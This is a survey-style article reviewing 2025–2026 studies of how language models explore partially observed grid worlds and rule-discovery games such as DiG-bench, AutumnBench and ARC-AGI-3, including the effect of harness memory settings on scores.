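Suppose a player has two fragments and plenty of energy, and stands where a corridor running east meets one running north. The window shows a rule tile two cells to the east and bare floor to the north, so the rule tile looks like the better choice. The player first spends some energy on a scan, which in this invented example extends the view by two cells in every direction. The scan reveals a key fragment four cells to the north. The player walks north and picks it up without ever touching the rule tile.

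Without the scan, the player would have gone east, spent energy on the rule tile and gained nothing half the time. As in Battleship, looking was worthwhile because the result changed what the player did next. If the scan had shown only more floor to the north, the player would have gone east anyway, with less energy left.

### Success on three grid sizes

Each model played 50 games on each grid size, with all the disruptions active. The last two columns are averages over the games the model won. Touching a hazard, for example, lowers the score.

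| Model | Won, 6×6 (%) | Won, 8×8 (%) | Won, 10×10 (%) | Steps per win, 10×10 | Score per win, 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 | 85.2 | −28.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 | 41.7 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 | 73.4 | −22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 | 52.7 | −8.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

GPT-5.2 did steadily worse as the grid grew, while Gemini 3 Pro did worst on the middle size. Each success rate comes from 50 games, so most have a margin of error of about 13 points. Gemini's improvement from the middle grid to the largest could be chance, and so could the order of the four stronger models on the largest grid. Qwen3, which played with its reasoning mode off, won one game out of 150.

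The four stronger models did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps and then mostly moved. GPT-5 mini sensed much more than the others at the start and still did some sensing after finding fragments. Its winning runs were also the shortest on every grid size. On the largest grid, it needed about half as many steps as GPT-5.2 and ended with a much better score. Qwen3 spent many of its early turns interacting with tiles, rarely sensed anything and soon used up most of its energy.

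This pattern suggests that models walk less if they look around early. But the averages leave out lost games, so a model that wins only the easy ones will look efficient. That could explain GPT-5 mini's short wins on the two smaller grids, where it won less often than GPT-5.2. This explanation fits the largest grid less well, because GPT-5 mini won slightly more often there.

The prompt displays the score on every turn and includes a warning that actions have costs. Models therefore have little to work out before deciding to save steps and protect their score, though Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that some came to this on their own.

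### Luck, disruption and hidden cells

By default, WildGrid places only two of the three fragments a player needs. The third has to come from a rule tile or a latent cell. If a map has the default two rule tiles and no latent cells, a player who uses both tiles with high energy still fails to get a third fragment a quarter of the time, so no strategy could win more than 75% of games. Extra rule tiles or latent cells raise that limit, so luck probably accounts for some of the losses but not most. Luck also doesn't easily explain why scores fell on larger grids, which contain more latent cells.

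Limited sight also cannot explain much of the failure on the smallest grid. The outer wall of a 6 by 6 grid leaves a 4 by 4 area inside, and a player on any of the four central cells sees all of it. The models still lost at least half of these games. Most of the losses must have come from misread cells, hazards, latent cells, rule tiles and bad luck.

Larger grids hide more cells, but they also make games longer, which exposes the player to more disruptions. GPT-5.2's wins took 35 steps on average on the smallest grid, so they typically ended before the first scheduled jump. On the largest grid, they took 85 steps on average. The decline with grid size therefore can't be attributed to hidden cells alone. WildGrid also has no full-information condition, so the gathering loss can't be calculated.

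Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tried to separate the causes by switching on one disruption at a time, but they ran only five games per setting. A model that wins half its games in the long run has a 37.5% chance of winning either at most one or at least four out of five. Several of the surprising results could easily be due to chance. For example, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped to the landing tile every ten steps, and it did better with moderate noise than with none.

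Across all the games, the models often won more when a higher share of the cells were latent. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that hidden structure prompts the models to investigate more systematically. A simpler explanation is that latent cells can turn into key fragments, which are otherwise scarce.

The prompt may also account for some of the wandering. It includes the current window, recent actions and a short log of events, but no map of everything the player has seen. It also requires the model to output only an action, so the model can't write itself a note about a door it passed 30 steps ago.

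### Uncovering a map and reaching a goal

*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) removes most of these complications. Its 19 by 21 grids never change, moves never fail at random, and the player always knows where it is. Each move reveals the 5 by 5 area around the player, and the prompt contains the whole map uncovered so far, so the model doesn't have to remember it.

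Nine models attempted two tasks on the same three maps, with 400 steps for each. In the exploration task, the model had to uncover every cell. In the navigation task, it could see where the goal was from the start but not the walls in between. The table shows results for five of the models and for a player that moved at random. The prompts for these five models contained no worked examples.

| Player | Medium map uncovered (%) | Medium goal reached (%) | Hard map uncovered (%) | Hard goal reached (%) |
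|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 45.8 | 3 | 35.6 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 100 | 89.2 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.5 | 100 | 58.6 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.0 | 0 | 62.9 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2 | 0 | 43.0 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.1 | 0 | 16.0 | 0 |

Some models did well at only one of the two tasks, reaching the goal or exploring the map. GPT-OSS-120B always reached the goal on the hard map but uncovered only 59% of it when asked to explore. A visible goal gives the model a direction to head in, while exploration requires it to keep track of the cells it hasn't uncovered and go back for them. GPT-5-mini could uncover almost all of the medium map but never reached the goal there. Each difficulty level had only one map, so that failure may reflect a single awkward obstacle.

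On each map, five or six of the nine models uncovered less of the grid than the random player. Sandfuchs and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to move up and right. A model with this tendency would reach a corner and repeat the same few moves, sometimes for more than a hundred steps, whereas a random player eventually wanders out.

Adding five examples of moves and their results to the prompt had mixed effects. GPT-5 then uncovered the whole hard map, but GPT-OSS-120B uncovered less of it than before (45%). Llama reached the goal on the easiest map only 38% of the time, down from 100%.

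The shortest route to the goal is between 24 and 26 moves on every map, though the paper's figures for individual maps disagree slightly. GPT-5 averaged 26 moves on the easy map, 48 on the medium one and 32 on the hard one. Some of the extra moves are unavoidable because a player who doesn't know where the walls are will take some wrong turnings. It would be fairer to compare GPT-5 with a classical algorithm such as D* Lite, which plans the shortest route through the known part of the map and replans when it discovers a wall. Sandfuchs and colleagues left such algorithms out because they wanted to test models without tools, so we don't know how many of GPT-5's extra moves a good explorer would have avoided.

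### With and without fog

A model may also get lost because it navigates badly even with a complete map. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this by showing GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, the whole grid and having it move towards a goal one step at a time. They compared each move with the best routes found by A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm.

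On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. Wall layout mattered even more than grid size, as 100% of moves were correct on open grids but only 66.6% were correct in mazes. If a model makes this many wrong moves in a maze it can see, missing information will not be the cause of some of its failures in a hidden maze.

Arghal and colleagues also tested a version in which fog covered the grid. The agent could see up to three cells away unless a wall blocked the view, and whatever it had seen stayed visible. It also received the history of its moves. GPT-OSS-20B revisited areas it had already explored, bumped into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Neither more reasoning effort nor access to its earlier reasoning helped. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did not walk into walls but otherwise made the same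 mistakes.

The models' reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step from the current cell and hardly ever with earlier moves. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and programming doesn't carry over to mazes. They then dropped the fogged version and published no scores for it, so we can't compare the two versions to measure how much performance drops when models must gather the information themselves. The wasteful movement they describe is consistent with the results on the 19 by 21 grids, where GPT-5 always reached the goal but took a route nearly twice as long as the shortest one on the medium map.

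### Counting wasted moves

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to count such moves from a record of the agent's actions. At each cell in its game, the player sees the cell's position, which directions are open and whether the cell contains a task. Some tasks can be completed only after others, so a player who finds task B early might have to complete task A elsewhere and then return to B. The player wins by completing a final task, and can take at most three times as many steps as the map has walkable cells.

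At every step, a program lists the player's targets, which are the unvisited cells the player knows about and the known tasks that are ready to complete. Once the final task is ready, it becomes the only target. A move is an error if it brings the player no closer to any target. It counts as an exploration error if the only targets were unvisited cells, and as an exploitation error if the only targets were known tasks. If the player could reasonably have pursued either, it counts as both.

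Distance alone would miss a player who paces back and forth between two targets, since every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also calculate a staleness score, which starts again from zero whenever the player enters a new cell or completes a task:

S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of loops the player has closed, e is the number of times it has crossed a passage it had already crossed twice, and n is the number of times it has visited a cell it had already visited twice. When there are several targets, a move that raises S is an error even if it brings the player closer to one of them. Suppose a player in the middle of an explored corridor steps up, back, down and back again. The last step puts it in the middle for the third time, so n rises to 1 and the step counts as an error.

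The allowance of two crossings comes from classical algorithms for exploring an unknown network, which never need to use a passage more than twice. The standard is lenient because it accepts a move toward any unvisited cell, even one that a good explorer would leave until later. An earlier study, *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025), divided the reward that agents missed into an exploration gap and an exploitation gap.

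Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won every game. Across 13 models, the rate of exploration errors (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 95% of the variation in success, while the rate of exploitation errors accounted for less than 1%. The game's design partly explains this difference, because a player can't complete a task it hasn't found, and a player that finds few tasks has few chances to misuse what it knows.

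Adding a sentence to the prompt that told GPT-4.1 to prioritize exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%, according to Park and colleagues' project page. Adding a summary to every turn helped more. The summary listed the cells visited, the reachable cells not yet visited, and the tasks found, completed and ready. A simple program compiled it from the player's earlier observations, all of which were already in the conversation.

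| Model | Success (%) | Exploration error rate | Steps per win |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0 | 0.297 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1 with summary | 92.6 | 0.053 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9 | 0.172 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with summary | 88.9 | 0.030 | 68.0 |

Much of these models' poor exploration therefore came from failing to keep track of which cells they had visited, and a few lines of bookkeeping code largely fixed it. But the program also listed the reachable unvisited cells, which is the first step of a classical exploration algorithm, so the model only had to choose among them.

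Meaningful names can also help a model decide where to go next. The tasks normally have random names such as D7UX. When Park and colleagues replaced these with names from a pasta recipe, GPT-4.1's wins rose from three to nine out of 20, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won five with either set of names.

### Notes the model writes itself

Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, tested whether models could keep their own record of a maze as they explored it. The player knows the maze's size and its own starting cell, but receives only short text messages, such as a report that a wall blocked its move. It must find a key, a treasure and the exit. In some mazes, rivers carry the player in a direction it has to work out, and pits move it to other pits.

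Small models did poorly even on tiny mazes. On one set of 3 by 3 mazes, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 11% of attempts, compared with 24% for random moves. On 5 by 4 mazes with rivers and pits and a limit of 200 steps, GPT-5 mini and random moves each succeeded 3% of the time, while GPT-5.5 reached about 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 40%. When these two models first wrote a note about what they had explored and what they planned to do, their success rates rose to 60% and 70%. The small models solved none of these mazes even with notes.

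Potapov concludes that the models don't build up this information internally, even though it follows from the history of their moves. The evidence is weak because the stronger models were run only a few times, and because writing a note also gives a model an extra round of computation before each move. Potapov says the results are far below what people achieve but reports no human scores. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are the newest models in any of these grid studies, so the results may understate what the strongest models can do by late 2026.

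A model can also have the information it needs and still choose the wrong move. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on 5 by 5 grids. The models could see only the four adjacent cells, but cells they had already seen stayed in memory. The best model reached the goal within 24 steps in 58% of games. Depending on the model, 33% to 81% of games included at least one stretch of moving back and forth between the same positions.

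Luo and colleagues then trained a linear formula to predict the best move from the model's internal activations. They defined the best move as the first step of the shortest route on the map known so far, treating unseen cells as open. In 34% to 58% of positions, the formula identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened less than 2% of the time.

The formula was fitted to correct answers on 1,200 maps, so its success shows that the activations contained enough information to identify the best move, though the models may not have worked it out themselves. But Luo and colleagues also improved the models' results by altering the activations in directions associated with better moves, which suggests that some of this information could have guided the models' choices.

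Arghal and colleagues found a different problem on their larger, fully visible grids. They decoded a blurred map from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, and 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been correct on that map. Both studies included GPT-OSS-20B, so the same model may have an accurate internal map of a small grid but use it poorly, and its map may become less accurate as the grid grows.

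## Games whose rules must be found by experiment

In the grid studies, players mostly knew what their moves did and what they had to reach. In other games, the player gets a few unlabelled controls and has to find out by trial and error how the world works and what counts as winning.

In August 2026, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues released *DiG-bench* (short for "discovery in games"), a test for which they built 70 games of this kind. The player sees only a short string of text, usually a single line, so a model doesn't have to interpret pictures. Each action is one character, and most games offer fewer than ten actions. A game has between one and 16 levels. Each level has a step limit, and a player who reaches it loses a life. The instructions explain all this, but not what the actions do or how to complete a level.

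The rules are meant to be unfamiliar. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, stepping over an underscore reverses the order of the goals.

Many of the games include a sandbox, called creative mode, where the player can try things out. Its rules are the same as the main game's or close to them, and steps taken there don't count toward the level's limit. The sandbox usually starts from a different position, so the player can't work out a solution there and copy it into the main game.

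### A bridge that is too short

Game P-21 shows what the sandbox is for. By the third level, the player has learned to build a bridge by holding an object shown as "n" and pressing the full stop. But the third level has a triple barrier, "vvv", which the bridge is too short to cross.

The player enters the sandbox and discovers by experiment that building while standing on a tile shown as "~" makes the bridge three times as long. Back in the main game, it can no longer win the level from its current position, so it uses up its remaining steps to start again. On the second attempt, it carries the "~" to the barrier, stands on it, builds the longer bridge and crosses to the goal.

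The experiment in the sandbox brought the player no closer to the goal, and a player that only made moves toward the goal would probably never have tried it. Battleday and colleagues wanted to test for this kind of experimentation, so they don't penalize extra steps within the limit.

A Battleship captain can calculate which question will reveal the most because the possible boards are known. In P-21, the player isn't told that tiles can change the length of a bridge, so it has to think of that possibility or discover it by accident before testing it.

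### The same games with the rules supplied

Battleday and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro play all 70 games again with a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, but no advice on strategy. It won 69 games, compared with 18 without the rules. The gathering loss was about 73 percentage points, larger than any in the medical interviews. In the one game it still lost, it completed seven of the eight levels with the rules and two without them.

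Gemini also almost stopped using the sandbox once it had the rules. This is consistent with the value of information, since Gemini had little left to learn from the sandbox. Gemini's results with the rules also rule out an inability to plan ahead or keep track of the game as explanations for the 52 losses, because a model with either problem would have kept losing after reading the rules.

However, the description gives Gemini the rules themselves, which is more than the evidence a good experimenter would collect. It is equivalent to a diagnosis, which the full file in Hx2Dx Arena left out. The 73 points could therefore reflect poor experiments, wrong conclusions from good experiments, or both. Transcript transfer, in which Gemini would work out the rules from a stronger model's experiments, could separate these explanations, but Battleday and colleagues don't report such a test.

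### What the human baseline means

Eight models played all 70 games without extra tools. The weakest, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one game and the strongest, Claude Opus 5, won 50. Between them, the models won 57 games, but only nine of the 20 in the two hardest of the seven tiers. Battleday and colleagues sorted the games into tiers by how hard they were for machines, so the hardest tiers were bound to contain the games that models lose.

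The charts of these results include a line at 100% for people because, for each game, at least one person won on a first attempt. The line is not an average, so a game would still count as beaten if one player won and nine gave up. The players came from professional networks and puzzle-solving communities, some used pen and paper, and some games took more than an hour. Battleday and colleagues collected these attempts only to confirm that people could win the games, and they publish no figure for how often a typical player does.

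The models' combined score of 57 is therefore a fairer comparison with the human score than Opus 5's 50. People still score higher, though the number of attempts behind their perfect score is unknown. Gemini was no slower than people on the levels it could beat, averaging 46 steps to their 49.

### Exploring first, with the question to follow

DiG-bench measures whether a player wins, and a player can win without understanding much of the game. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested understanding more directly. In their test, AutumnBench, the player first explores a small grid world with no goal or score for as long as it likes. It then takes one of three tests:

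- predicting a hidden part of a scene by choosing from six options
- spotting the moment when one of the world's rules changes
- reaching a target arrangement without being able to start over

The 43 worlds, which include simulations of plant growth and sandcastle building, provide 129 tasks. The player knows which kind of test is coming but not the particular question, so it has to learn how the world works in general.

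Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better on all three kinds of test. The human score is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, so again it isn't an average. Warrier and colleagues chose this percentile to represent someone making an effort, since some online participants weren't.

During the exploration phase, people used the reset button, which returns the world to its starting state, at least once in every world. Claude did not use it in 31 of the 43 worlds, and the other models did not use it in three to eight. People also tended far more than the models to repeat much the same actions after a reset as before it.

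Repeating actions in this way lets a player run a controlled experiment. If a plant grows after the player clicks a cloud, the player can reset the game and wait without clicking to see whether the plant grows anyway. The models' written reasoning suggests that they treated clicks and key presses as the informative actions and rarely considered that they could also learn by waiting or starting over.

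The models also waited less than people did, but that comparison is unfair because the human version of the game ran in real time and recorded a wait whenever a person did nothing. The evidence from resets is better, though it doesn't prove that resetting would have raised the models' scores.

Some of the models' errors came after exploration, and more exploration would not have fixed them. In the prediction test, models sometimes noticed that the scene contradicted a rule they had learned but still answered according to that rule.

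### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test with many more published results, provides the best record of how this ability has changed. The ARC Prize Foundation made its 135 games by hand, and 25 of them are public. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning involves. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so that players couldn't rely on what they already knew.

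Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Unlike DiG-bench, ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency. The score for a level is:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A model that needs fewer actions than people gets a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more because they require more understanding of the game.

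To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people. A model that completed every level at that pace would still score 4%. At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%, so these models must have completed very few levels.

A score of 100% is well above what an average person achieves. The human figure for each level excludes people who failed that level. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

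### Eight months of scores

The table shows how scores on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models, rose during 2026. The adapted setup lets a model use its developer's features for retaining its earlier reasoning.

| Model | Month | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
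| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) gives Astra's score on the standard setup, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives Fable's. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable without specifying the setup, which can hardly be the standard one.

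Models also came to waste fewer actions, and those that understood a game generally played it about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected them to need much more exploration than people even after they learned to solve the games. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra with the adapted setup and maximum reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

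### How the early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded games by two models that scored under 0.5%. The models usually noticed what an action did. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth step that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to rotate the container and then pour to copy a target picture.

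Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, the old arcade game with a bat and ball, and spent its actions testing that theory.

Winning a level sometimes hurt a model's later play. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That belief was good enough for an easy level, but the second level required the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing them, and Opus never recovered. Its mistake resembles a doctor's anchoring, except that an early success had seemed to confirm the wrong idea.

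These descriptions fit the low scores, but they leave open whether the models reasoned badly or simply forgot. The standard setup made forgetting likely.

### A setup that threw away the model's reasoning

A harness is the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its history and carries out its actions. OpenAI examined the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness after GPT-5.6 Sol scored unexpectedly low. The model reasons privately before it acts, and the harness deleted that reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn, using only its past moves and short notes.

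The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen of 64 by 64 cells takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 screens.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning, and it had the model summarize conversations that grew too long instead of deleting the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

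OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its score, but the foundation later found a similar effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra on both setups. Remembering earlier thinking helped Astra more than extra thinking on each turn. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than on the standard setup with maximum effort.

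Other harnesses go further and impose a method. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything seen so far and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% this way on the public games, with no change to the model. The system replayed low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which accounts for some of the improvement. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent system.

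A harness can also contain its designers' solutions. Before launch, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation therefore keeps handmade harnesses off its official leaderboard. OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain nothing about games. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts such settings if any customer can use them, though he acknowledges that they make it harder to compare developers fairly.

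### Why harnesses did not help in DiG-bench

Battleday and colleagues also tried agentic harnesses, which give a model tools such as the ability to write and run code, on the 20 hardest DiG-bench games. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with them than without, and neither did Opus 5 in Prime Agent, a product that had scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol played only with harnesses, so it is unknown whether the harnesses helped them.

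The difference from ARC-AGI-3 is probably due to memory. DiG-bench's basic harness already preserved each model's reasoning where the developer allowed it, and because the games are short strings, the whole history fitted into the model's input in about 94% of runs. A better harness therefore had little forgetting to fix. The models still had to think of the right experiment, and being able to run code doesn't help with that. But because models mostly had one attempt at each game, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit from the better harness.

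Battleday and colleagues also rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level, although it had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. The researchers take this as a sign that much of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty lies in seeing and spatial reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 could solve a game from the same grids once it had the Duke harness.

Neither result is conclusive. The rewritten games removed the grid, but they also restored Gemini's access to its earlier reasoning, came from the easier public set and lost some of the original spatial logic. Running the original grids with that access restored would show how much of the improvement came from it alone.

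### Better models, and practice on similar games

Memory can't explain the whole rise. On the standard setup alone, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 79% in November, even though models on that setup lost their private reasoning after each action and had to rely on notes they chose to keep. GPT-6 Astra kept unusually good notes. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record the positions of objects, what each control did and the moves it planned.

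The memory settings helped earlier models less. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% with them on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with similar settings on the harder ones. It remains unclear how the models themselves improved, and in particular whether their training included practice on such games.

Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorizing solutions, but the foundation worried from the start that a developer could generate huge numbers of similar games and train on those. It believes something similar happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. In one case, a Gemini model correctly assumed which number stood for which color in an ARC puzzle, although the prompt didn't explain the code.

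How far this happened with ARC-AGI-3 is unknown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on several stages of training for the model's abilities but does not list the games or exercises involved. Battleday and colleagues suspect that developers now train models on so many interactive tasks that a new short game often resembles a mixture of old ones. Chollet predicted that a leading model would master the test in about a year, depending on how directly developers targeted it. In a post copied by the forum user mvkel, he said it took about half that time.

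Systems built specifically for these games can score well. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. The same group won a small preview competition in 2025 with 12.58%, using a network that learned which actions would change the screen. The two competitions used different games, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Entrants can design their systems for this one test, so a high score is little evidence of how those systems would handle anything else.

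Training on similar games affects what the score predicts, though it isn't cheating in any ordinary sense, since people also get better at puzzle games by playing them. Astra may have learned a general habit of testing its guesses, which should carry over to unfamiliar software, or it may have learned what ARC-like games tend to contain, which may not carry over.

### What the gap between the setups means

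GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted setup and 70.3% in the standard one. The adapted score is the better estimate of what a customer would get, because OpenAI's own products preserve reasoning in the same way. The standard setup applies the same rules to every developer and tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should be able to do that too, and now reports both scores.

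Since the games are the same, the 30 missing points can't come from an inability to work out the rules. They come from the model losing track of what it had already worked out. Similarly, GPT-4.1 explored better in Park and colleagues' grid game when a program listed the cells it had visited. The gap was 37 points for GPT-6 Astra and about 19 for Fable 5.2.

Comparing scores across the two setups exaggerates progress. TNW admits that it first reported GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. Astra scored 62.7% on that setup, which is still a remarkable rise for two months.

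### How lasting is the weakness?

The best language models went from almost complete failure to near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 in about six months, which is strong evidence that language models can learn by experiment. The five models tested in AutumnBench all predate this improvement, so newer models may not share their tendency not to reset.

Results on the hardest DiG-bench games suggest that models still struggle with difficult discoveries, even though they have improved on easier ones. Opus 5 in Prime Agent had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-3's public games, yet it won fewer than half of the 20 hardest games in DiG-bench. Newer models would probably win more, since Battleday and colleagues finished their tests on August 11, about three weeks before GPT-6 Astra appeared, and ARC-AGI-3 scores have jumped since then.

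Success in these games may also not carry over to other active tasks. A game gives immediate, accurate feedback on every action, however often the player repeats it. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of language models, is impressed by Astra's symbolic notes but considers their robustness the key open question. *PersonaCUABench* offers some evidence on this question, as GPT-6 Astra met fewer than half of the requirements in its rewritten web tasks.

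Cheaper models have gained much less. In ARC Prize's results, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%. Most of the results in Hx2Dx Arena and Ask2Decide come from models of this class.

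## Why models stop looking too early, and what training changes

One explanation for these failures is that developers train language models largely on problems that include everything needed to solve them, such as exam questions and programming exercises, and reward the right answer. A model trained this way gets little practice at noticing missing information and earns no reward for asking for it.

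If this explanation is right, models should stop looking too early even in simple searches that need no specialist knowledge, and training on tasks with hidden facts should help. Experiments support the first prediction, but whether training helps depends on what it rewards.

### Settling for the first good result

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives models three search tasks with a fixed number of queries. Only the best result found counts, and each task contains a trap, a fairly good result that is easy to find.

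- HillSearch hides a curve over the numbers from 0 to 10. The model names a number and learns the height of the curve there. The curve has seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high.
- TreeSearch hides rewards along branching paths. Some paths pay well early and then level off, while others start low and keep rising.
- MaxSatSearch has 15 true/false switches and 120 hidden conditions. The model chooses a setting for all the switches and learns how many conditions it meets. Eighty of the conditions are copies of a single one, which requires four particular switches to be right.

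For each task, the researchers also wrote a few-line program that explores widely and then builds on what it finds. On HillSearch, the program spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range and uses the rest near the best point found so far. On MaxSatSearch, it tries random settings for half of its queries, then changes one switch at a time.

The table shows the average share of the best possible score that each player reached with 48 queries. In the "split" columns, the model ran four separate searches of 12 queries each, and only the best result counted.

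| Player | Hill | Hill, split | Tree | Tree, split | MaxSat | MaxSat, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.97 | – | 0.96 | – | 0.84 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, more reasoning | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

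None of the ten models and settings tested beat the simple program on any task in a single search. Two models were also tested with larger budgets, and they improved much less than the programs did.

In one failed HillSearch game, Qwen2.5 7B spread its first six queries across the range and made the other 42 near low hills. In TreeSearch, it followed a path to the end even when the path's rewards were low. In MaxSatSearch, it changed only a few switches at a time. That strategy gives no clue about the repeated condition, which counts only when all four of its switches are right. Trying 24 random settings would meet that condition at least once about 79% of the time.

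Splitting the budget cannot help an ideal player, because a single search could make the same 48 queries. But if a model has a 30% chance of finding the best result in 12 queries, four fresh attempts have a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of succeeding at least once. A single long search does worse than that if the model stays where it started. Replacing the history with periodic summaries also raised Qwen2.5 7B's best HillSearch score from 0.33 to 0.62. The summaries identified unexplored gaps and included a question about whether the model was stuck, so some of the gain probably came from these hints.

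GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores understate what it can do, although more reasoning didn't help GPT-5-mini. The researchers designed both the traps and the programs, and in other tasks it is often sensible to stay near a good result. The experiment shows that the models tend to settle early, but it can't show that training caused this.

### Training on task success can reduce exploration

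In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and becomes more likely to repeat the actions from its better attempts. The tasks came from the text worlds ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and from TextCraft, a crafting game, and models were rewarded only for completing them.

The researchers then put each model in these worlds with no task and told it to learn as much as it could in up to 100 steps. They measured coverage, the share of a prepared list of locations, objects and possible actions that the model discovered. They also gave each model's findings to an untrained Qwen3-4B, which attempted the tasks with and without them.

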